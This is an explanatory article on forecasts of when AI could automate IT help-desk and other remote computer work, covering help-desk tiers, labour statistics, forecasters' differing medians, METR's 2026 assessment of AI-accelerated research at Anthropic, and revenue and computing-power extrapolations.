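# When AI could take over IT support and other remote computer work: forecasts and the order of automation

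## IT support, remote work and what it means for AI to replace a worker

IT support means helping people in an organisation with their computers, accounts, software and networks. The work is usually done by a help desk, a team that takes requests by phone, chat or email and tracks each one as a ticket until it is resolved. AI systems already sort tickets, answer common questions and reset passwords. Forecasters disagree about whether AI could do the whole job, and their estimates of when differ by decades. Some expect AI to be capable of nearly all work done at a computer within a few years, others think this will take a decade or more, and a third group expects slow change, one occupation after another.

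Few of these forecasts mention IT support by name. Most concern remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, whether or not anyone now does it from home. A job is automatable when an AI system could do it and automated when one does, which may be years later. Employment is a separate question, because employers may buy more support if it gets cheaper.

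### What help-desk staff do

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Computer Support Specialists* (2025), divides these workers into two groups. User support specialists, also called help-desk technicians, diagnose computer problems, record what users report, talk them through fixes, set up and repair equipment, train staff on new software, and warn managers about recurring problems. Network support specialists test and maintain networks, often under a systems administrator who handles the more complex work.

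Help desks typically sort this work into three tiers, according to IT Brew's *How automation is impacting the help desk* (2026). Tier 1 handles routine requests, and the standard example is a password reset. The technician confirms the caller's identity, triggers the reset and checks that the person can sign in. The identity check matters most because thieves also call help desks, pretending to be employees. Access requests are nearly as routine. When an employee needs a shared folder or an application, the technician finds out who has to approve it, gets the approval and adds the account to the right group.

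Tier 2 technicians handle problems that the standard procedure didn't fix. For example, an employee working from a hotel might be unable to connect to the company's VPN (virtual private network), the encrypted link that lets staff reach office systems remotely. The cause might be an expired password, a recent software update, a hotel network that blocks the connection, or a problem on the company's side. A tier 1 technician works through the usual checks. If those fail, a tier 2 technician reads the logs, finds out whether other users have the same problem, and changes one thing at a time until the connection works.

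Tier 3 consists of specialists, such as network engineers or a software supplier's staff, who handle the hard faults. When the sign-in system fails for a whole company, hundreds of tickets arrive about the same problem. Somebody has to recognise this, work out which recent change caused it, decide whether to reverse that change at the risk of breaking something else, and tell everyone what to do in the meantime. Much of this work is judging risk quickly and with other people.

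Replacing a laptop cuts across the support tiers. A technician anywhere can order the machine, move the account and install the software, but a person has to deliver the new laptop and collect the old one. Cables, printers, network switches, meeting-room screens and computers too broken to go online also have to be handled in person. The Bureau notes that some support specialists can telework, while others must be on site or travel to clients. Physical work is an ordinary part of the job. O*NET OnLine's *Computer User Support Specialists*, part of the US government's database of occupations, rates setting up equipment, including the cabling, at 74 for importance, the same as diagnosing problems and just above answering users' questions, at 70.

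IT support is a large occupation with middling pay. The career guide *Computer Support Specialists*, from the testing company Assessment.com, gives the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, which show about 903,000 jobs in 2025, with 750,600 in user support and 152,500 in network support. Median annual pay in May 2025 was $76,220 for network support and $61,860 for user support. The lowest-paid tenth of user support workers earned $40,980 or less and the highest-paid tenth earned $100,540 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. Mean pay for user support was $67,330, a little under the US average of $69,770, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

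The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that user support will lose 3.5% of its jobs by 2035 and that network support will gain 1.2%. By comparison, its *Employment Projections* (2026) show all jobs growing by 3.5% and computer and mathematical jobs by 7.3%. A year earlier, the Bureau had attributed the expected decline in user support to automated tools such as chatbots. The projected loss of 26,000 jobs in ten years is not an official estimate of what AI will be able to do. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026), the Bureau explains that it assumes technology will advance much as it has in the past, and that it does not intend the projections as forecasts. Someone who expects AI to do the whole job by 2030 rejects that assumption, so the projection is not evidence against their view. The Bureau also warns that its AI exposure categories, which rank occupations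 by how much of their work AI could do or speed up, are not estimates of worker replacement.

### Helping a worker, handling tickets, filling the job

Flexible substitution is the strongest sense in which AI could replace a technician. An AI system would fill the technician's whole role, including new and irregular tasks, with no more redesign of the work than hiring a person would need. A newly hired technician needs an account, a manager and some weeks to learn the place. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 89.9% of user support specialists in 2024 were in jobs that required on-the-job training, and 54.6% in jobs that required earlier work experience. This suggests that a flexible substitute would also have to learn local details on the job, such as which department still depends on an old accounting program, or whose approval actually matters for access to the payroll folder.

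Much of what vendors sell as AI for the help desk is weaker than this. In the mildest case, the AI drafts a reply or suggests a likely cause, and a technician decides what to do. In a stronger case, an AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal) handles certain tickets alone, such as password resets. But people at the company still choose which tickets it gets, connect it to the right systems, set its limits and take over whatever it cannot finish.

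The difference shows when something the AI depends on is wrong. IT Brew describes an automated help desk that relies on a configuration management database, the company's record of its machines and software and how they connect. If that record is out of date, the result is "just doing the wrong thing faster", according to Craig Mackereth of the support company Rimini Street. IT Brew also reports a new kind of ticket, for cases where the automation broke or could not solve the problem. Someone filling the whole role would be expected to notice the bad record and deal with the consequences, while an agent that handles selected tickets leaves both to the staff.

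An invented example shows how the share of tickets AI handles can differ from the share of work it saves. A help desk receives 1,000 tickets in a month. Of these, 600 are routine and take a technician 6 minutes each, or 60 hours in total. The other 400 take 33 minutes each, or 220 hours, so the month's work is 280 hours. If AI handles every routine ticket alone without failing, it removes 60% of the tickets but only 21% of the hours, and the average time per ticket handled by staff rises from about 17 minutes to 33. If the AI instead fails on one routine ticket in ten, and each failure takes a technician as much time as a harder ticket, the saving drops from 60 hours to 27, less than a tenth of the total. A tool that closed no tickets by itself but cut the time for the 400 harder ones by a quarter would save 55 hours, nearly as much as fully automating the routine tickets.

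The numbers are made up, and a help desk with more password resets or quicker repairs would get different results, but the distinction between tickets and hours would still hold. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, made a similar point in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that people tend to think of a job as one activity, as if travel agents only booked flights and hotels. He said booking is a small fraction of what they do, so automating it would not automate the job. The same argument applies to password resets in tier 1 support, though the fraction of the work they make up varies from one help desk to another.

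### How much work is remote

The major forecasts are about remote work, and how much of the economy that covers depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had the language model GPT-4o label each task listed for US occupations in the O*NET database by whether a person could do it remotely. GPT-4o labelled about 34% of the tasks remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18%. The analyst checked a small random sample of the labels by hand.

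*How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, had reached a higher figure. It used survey answers about working conditions to rule out occupations, such as those where people hardly ever use email or mostly work outdoors every day. It estimated that the remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and about 46% of all wages, since these jobs pay better than average. Epoch AI suggests that its own figure, 13% of occupations, differs because the two counts had different purposes. The 2020 paper estimated what people could manage from home for a while in a pandemic, at a standard everyone accepted because they had to. Epoch AI estimated what an AI agent with control of a computer might take over, and for that purpose a doctor's video call is a poor substitute for an examination.

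IT support is hard to classify in either count. User support would probably fail the test of the five most important tasks, because its list includes setting up equipment and making minor repairs. Yet many people in the occupation work on phone and chat desks and never handle a user's machine. Forecasts about fully remote jobs therefore apply directly to them, but to only part of the work of a technician who also carries laptops around a building. This is an inference from the task list, and employers could change which tasks need someone on site, for example by having manufacturers ship laptops that configure themselves when the employee first signs in.

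### What forecasters count as full automation

Forecasters who give a date for "AI that can do remote work" may have quite different events in mind. Habryka, in *AI Timelines* (2023), asked three of them for the year by which AI would be able to replace "99% of current fully remote jobs". Because the question is about what AI is able to replace, a company that could automate its help desk but chooses not to does not delay the date. "Current" excludes new kinds of work that appear later, and "fully remote" excludes technicians who handle laptops in person. The 99% threshold can be met even if AI still can't do a few of the jobs.

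A stricter measure is whether AI can be a drop-in replacement for a remote worker. When Patel asked Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu when to expect this, Erdil said about 2045. Besiroglu replied that it depended on whether the AI had to do "literally everything that can be done remotely" or only most things. Erdil meant everything, and Besiroglu's date for that was five years or 20% earlier.

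The wording of a forecast affects its date because a whole job can be automated only when AI can do the last of its tasks. The date for 99% of jobs can therefore be much earlier than the date for all remote work, which depends on whichever remote task in the economy proves hardest for AI. To use made-up figures, one forecaster could consistently believe that AI will be able to do most remote tasks by 2028, 99% of fully remote jobs by 2034 and the final task in 2045. A newspaper could report any of the three as the year AI takes over remote work.

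For IT support, a forecast of when AI can do all remote work gives only a latest date. If AI can do all remote work by 2045, it can do the remote part of a help desk's work by then, but that could happen in 2044 or fifteen years sooner. The 99% measure works much the same way, except that support might be in the last 1%.

Other forecasters ask when AI will be better than human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one respect that is a far higher bar than a help desk needs, since nobody expects a tier 1 technician to outdo the best network engineers. AI would probably reach the level of a competent technician first. But these forecasts consider tasks separately, and a job may involve more than its individual tasks. When Patel suggested that the other things people do on a computer are just made up of things like booking a flight, Erdil answered that they are not disconnected, and that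 putting simple pieces together is the hard part. If Erdil is right, AI could beat experts on nearly every separate test and still be unable to run a support desk through a bad week. People who think combining tasks is just another skill, which AI will learn as it learned the others, don't expect this gap.

### Reading a median and its range

Most forecasters summarise their view with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. In Habryka's dialogue, the medians for the 99% question were 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 for Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and 40 for Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Counted from November 2023, these fall in about 2027, 2036 and 2063. All three answered the same question, so the gap between their forecasts does not come from using different definitions.

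A median forecast has half the probability on each side, but the probability can be spread very differently before and after that date, so the median is not necessarily when the forecaster expects the event to happen. Erdil's forecast in the dialogue is an example. Cotra and Kokotajlo both worked from models in which the main question is how much computing power advanced AI requires and when developers will have it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that such a model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to advanced AI and expected a much longer wait.

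Erdil gave half the weight to a view whose median was about 2036. That implies roughly a one-in-four chance that 99% of fully remote jobs would be automatable by then, even though Erdil's overall median was 2063. The estimate is rough, but it shows why the range matters more than the median to, say, a company deciding whether to sign a ten-year help desk contract or a 20-year-old deciding whether to train for help desk work.

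Forecasters also revise their dates. By April 2025 Erdil's date was 2045, some 18 years earlier than the 2023 answer, even though it was for a stricter measure. Anyone comparing two forecasts therefore has to check when each was made as well as what it was about. Kokotajlo's 2023 median is the earliest of the three dates, in late 2027. If the average help desk still needs a human technician after that, this alone will not prove the forecast wrong, because a median of four years leaves an even chance that the wait is longer.

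## The view that all remote work becomes automatable within a few years

The forecasters with the earliest dates expect AI companies to automate their own jobs first, starting with programming and then AI research, so they don't expect automation to spread through the economy one occupation at a time. Progress would then speed up sharply, and within months or a few years AI could do nearly everything people do at a computer. That would include the remote part of help-desk work, even if nobody had tried to automate it specifically.

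### From coding to all computer work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, divides this path into milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

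Each milestone should bring the next one closer. AI coders build and debug experiments, so human researchers can test more ideas in a week. Automated researchers also decide which ideas are worth testing, a skill the group calls research taste. This work produces better models, which are in turn better researchers. In 2023 Kokotajlo described the speed-up as a curve that starts with engineers working slightly faster. Later, each researcher has a team of virtual engineers that work at ten times human speed and sometimes make silly mistakes. Where the curve is steep, something like a million AI agents do the research while people watch the results improve.

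On this view, IT support has no particular place in the order of automation. AI companies want systems that write code and run experiments, because that work speeds up their own progress in a way that help desk work does not. Cotra expected the first such systems to have something like instincts for coding, with awkward gaps elsewhere. A company could then have AI that designs better AI while a help desk still needs a technician to find out why an employee can't connect from a hotel. Cotra thought generally capable systems would follow these specialised ones within only a few years. AI would then become able to do the work of support technicians, bookkeepers and paralegals at about the same time. The forecasters do not discuss help desks, so this account of IT support is inferred from the order of their milestones.

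Outsiders might see little of this while it happened. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to use AI engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy, since a tool for a company's own staff needs less polish than a product for the public.

### Why Kokotajlo said 4 years and Cotra 13

The 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated asked participants how long it would be until 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed even though both based their forecasts on computing power.

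Kokotajlo thought that training such an AI would take less computing power, by a few factors of ten. Much of the difference came from how an AI learns long tasks. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback within a second, but someone running a company may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. If AI needs a great deal of practice on tasks with slow feedback, training takes far more computing power. Kokotajlo expected a less demanding method to work, with about 100 trillion pieces of quick practice in predicting what comes next and perhaps 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days) each. Cotra had come to see something like this as the default, but expected it to need bigger models and more tinkering. The models of 2023 were poor at learning a new skill from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Useful products had also arrived about two years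 later than Cotra had pictured.

In 2023 AI companies could still get far more computing power simply by spending more. Cotra expected this to last three or four years, until a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars. Further growth would then depend on new data centres and chip factories, which take longer to build. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace remote workers would arrive before this slowdown, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. The slowdown turns a moderate disagreement about computing power into a large one about dates, because anyone who expects such AI to arrive later also has to expect slower progress towards it.

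They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo accepted that plans overrun, and had reached 2027 by doubling the time for a route he could easily imagine ending in 2025. But he argued that trends don't overrun the way plans do, since people don't halve the projected rate of progress in computer chips to be safe after decades of steady improvement. He found it very implausible that delays would justify adding 15 years to his median.

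Kokotajlo sketched a short scenario and asked how each step would change the others' probability of human-level AI by 2027. In the fourth step, millions of people treat an AI as a co-worker and give it their passwords, and researchers at AI companies become about twice as productive. Kokotajlo would then put the probability at 90%, Cotra at 75% and Erdil at 30%. In the fifth step, AI does nearly all of an AI company's research, and all three would put it at 87% or higher. However, Erdil said he might not raise his estimate at all if AI could automate the research but not the other tasks of running the company. He did not expect that combination, whereas Cotra thought it quite possible. Erdil's condition matters for help desks because support is one of the tasks outside research.

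About a year later, Cotra reported a substantially earlier forecast. AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as Cotra expected on tasks that take an expert up to a few hours. The agents still seemed far more useful to programmers than to anyone else. This fits the idea that coding will be automated first, but it leaves open when other remote work could be automated.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

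In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, within a year. According to Kokotajlo, one of its authors, the team's medians were already somewhat later than 2027, and by the end of 2025 they were "a bit longer still". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him as saying his new date was around 2030.

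That December 2025 update came with a new forecasting model. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色) reports its representative dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki explains that the older model relied heavily on AI improving its own software, while the new one accounted for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The authors' personal medians for the Automated Coder were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for his colleague Eli Lifland.

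In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's rapid take-off would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%.

The forecasts began to shift to earlier dates in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The main reason was that they thought the time horizon for coding was growing faster. The time horizon is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it for coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's new estimate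 was 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

That second change shows how much depends on judgement, since nobody knows which time horizon is enough to replace a team of engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this a huge weakness of the method, and in August 2026 they switched to one they preferred. The new method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this number keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19,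 which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 was uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff produced an estimate of 4. The new method made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

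### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff examined data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

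METR's main measurement used Anthropic's index of its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

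METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a wide margin of error, and Lorica adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic still mostly used the models as assistants. They told METR that AI working entirely alone contributed less, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

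Estimates of the effect range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, according to Lorica, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index may also overstate progress on messier work, because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR noted that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

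Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had said a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and had cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects.

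Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. METR also reported that much of the removed evidence could support several interpretations and that its own researchers were unsure how to read it.

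Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had not been exaggerating in public. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic conceded in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that the true figure might be above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

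### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its dates again. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Counting four-fifths of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model had shown a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

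All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
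| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November rows concern a harder milestone than the April ones, so the forecasts moved further than the dates alone suggest. The new date is based partly on several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty in the input estimates. Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods mostly use data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

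The authors also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Running a help desk requires much less capable AI, so anyone who accepts this forecast should think it at least as likely that remote support will be automatable by then. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the authors want companies and governments to slow it.

Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher has less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He complains that people are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring earlier signs.

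Patel, whose 2025 interview with Erdil gave the later dates a wide audience, changed his mind in the same week. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was persuaded by AI's progress in mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him comparing a 2023 model that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers with an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that in AI research, as in mathematics, great persistence turns up many results that people have missed. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a mathematician can check a proof without running anything, while an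 AI researcher usually has to run an experiment and wait.

### Whether experiments, computing power and data set a limit

Erdil makes a broader version of this objection. Research needs experiments, computing power and real-world data as well as researchers, and if those other inputs don't speed up too, automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for them.

If AI made coding instant but researchers spent half their time on work it couldn't speed up, their output could at most double. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this argument about Anthropic's engineers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A 2026 post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that engineers at the leading companies were working about 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering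 is only part of research labour, better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress.

In 2023 Kokotajlo replied that roughly half of past progress had come from better algorithms and that many more improvements remained to be found. He thought his team at OpenAI could improve algorithms about ten times as fast with AI engineers that worked at ten times human speed. Cotra expected a much smaller speedup at first, because companies would have to reorganise their work around such engineers.

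METR's finding counts against the strict version of the objection. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled, whereas AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Yet staff reported being 12 times as productive, while the company moved only about twice as fast. Staff probably exaggerated somewhat, but the rest of the gap is what one would expect if experiments and other slow steps were already holding the work back.

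The evidence on computing power is harder to interpret. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't cover the computing power researchers use for experiments, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of these obstacles several times during the work.

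Even without such an obstacle, a speed-up in AI research may not sustain itself. In a simplified picture, each improvement in AI makes researchers faster, which leads to a further improvement. If each improvement is a fifth as large as the one before, the total is only 1.25 times the original gain. If each is larger than the one before, progress keeps accelerating. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the real loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Noahpinion reports a similar conclusion from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last.

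When Naam wrote in September 2026, he could also argue that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since made that argument largely out of date with its data on unreleased models. The report does not refute his estimate of the feedback loop's strength, because one year of faster progress at one company cannot show whether each round of improvement is larger than the last.

2026 has brought less evidence about data than about the other limits. Lifland and his co-authors acknowledged in August that their model assumes data will improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland guessed that treating data separately would make the forecast dates a bit later. In Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario, the data comes from millions of customers using an AI, which the company trains on its successes and failures. Cotra answered that developers could train AI directly on whatever work they wanted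 it to do, without waiting for it to learn unfamiliar tasks as well as people do.

METR's index and Patel's example from mathematics both concern work with answers that are easy to check, so neither shows whether these replies are right for messier jobs. Help-desk work falls in between. A user can confirm that the VPN works again, and a reopened ticket shows that a fix failed. But the records of how technicians reached their answers are spread across thousands of companies' ticket systems, and some of what technicians know was never written down. Automating AI research would not by itself give an AI company access to that experience. The company would have to buy it, imitate it, or gain it by putting AI agents to work on real help desks, which it could do only as fast as employers allow.

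## The view that full automation of remote work is a decade or more away

Erdil's doubts about experiments, computing power and data lead him to a much later date. In April 2025 his median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, or roughly 2045, and he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within 10 years. His forecast is early by most people's standards, as he points out in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), but most people in AI expected full automation sooner. Besiroglu's forecast is somewhat earlier, at about 2040.

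Both men had a business interest in the subject. In 2025 they left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, an automation startup. It builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and grading systems for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Patel had invested in Mechanize and disclosed this when he published their interview. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August 2026, and Google had completed its deal to hire Mechanize's staff by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Erdil now works at Google DeepMind too.

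This interest could bias them in either direction. A company that sells automation might want customers to think automation is close, but Mechanize's products are worth more if AI needs a lot of practice on realistic work, which is also a premise of the long forecast.

### Extending NVIDIA's revenue to $20 trillion

Erdil first considers which trend to extend. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could do. Extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. AI looks more impressive every year, but nobody knows how impressive it must look before it can do a job. Erdil chooses revenue, particularly that of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips. NVIDIA publishes results every quarter and sells to both AI companies and large technology companies.

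Erdil then estimates the annual revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs that can be done from home pay 46% of US wages. Together, these figures imply about $7.4 trillion a year in wages for remote-capable jobs. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because such jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

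NVIDIA's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, or about $140 billion a year. It would have to double about seven times to reach $20 trillion. At roughly one doubling a year, Erdil's extrapolation reaches that level in 7 to 8 years, in 2032 or 2033.

He does not expect that pace to last. Since early 2023 NVIDIA's annualised revenue had grown by about $20 billion each quarter, which is linear rather than exponential growth. Extending that trend gives a timeline of about 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. He also points to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed tenfold, and by his count inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

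As a compromise, Erdil assumes the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first takes nine months, seven doublings take nearly 20 years. If the first takes a year, they take 26 years. He says any real slowdown, whatever its exact size, pushes full automation well past 8 years. He expects growth to speed up eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and companies reinvest the proceeds in chips, factories and power.

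The $20 trillion threshold may be too high, because if AI does the same work more cheaply than people, full automation would bring in less than today's wages. Revenue also depends on how quickly employers buy AI, so it is better evidence of when work will be automated than of when AI could do it.

Extrapolating from AI's past economic impact could also fail if AI needs all the missing abilities together before it has a large effect, because revenue would then jump when the last one arrived. Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, raised this possibility in a 2025 podcast in which the two compared their forecasts, and Erdil agreed that one couldn't simply extrapolate in that case.

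### What the 2026 figures change

NVIDIA's growth has sped up since Erdil wrote. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62% in a year. A year later, quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Annualised revenue rose by about $77 billion in the latest quarter, nearly four times the amount in Erdil's straight line.

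Starting from the new figure changes the two extrapolations very differently. The table assumes that the next doubling takes a year.

| Starting quarter | Annualised revenue | Doublings needed to reach $20 trillion | Date with no slowdown | Date if growth falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To October 2024 | $140 billion | 7.2 | about 2032 | about 2052 |
| To October 2026 | $463 billion | 5.4 | about 2032 | about 2040 |

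The date with no slowdown stays the same because revenue doubled about 1.7 times in two years, close to the assumed pace. The date with a slowdown moves 12 years earlier, to 2040, if the latest growth rate is the new normal and the slowdown starts from there. If that rate was a temporary surge, the date stays in the 2050s. Under Erdil's slowdown, revenue would also have doubled about 1.7 times in two years, so the level of revenue fits it well, but the growth rate should have fallen and instead it rose.

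NVIDIA does not seem to expect a slump. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts.

Its sales are still only an indirect measure of what customers pay for AI. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products it sold in the latest quarter, and they buy chips to meet demand they expect later. If that demand falls short, growth could stop as suddenly as it did for internet companies.

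AI companies' revenue is more direct evidence. In early 2025 Erdil expected OpenAI to earn about $12 billion that year, three times as much as in 2024. If its revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach $20 trillion in about 2032. OpenAI's forecast at the time, $100 billion by 2029, implied that revenue would double every 16 months, and at that pace it would reach $20 trillion in about 2039. Besiroglu told Patel that OpenAI earning $100 billion a year would not change his mind much, because he thought it fairly likely, but that $500 billion would.

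### How much computing power remote work would need

Erdil also estimates when the world will have enough computing power. He calculates that if the price of computing keeps falling at its present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations 20 years from now. He assumes the world will then spend $10 trillion a year on data-centre computing, roughly a tenth of today's world output. That would buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ per second.

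He compares this with a common estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Eight billion brains would perform about 10²⁵, a tenth of what the data centres could do. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, roughly 1/2,000 of the total for all human brains.

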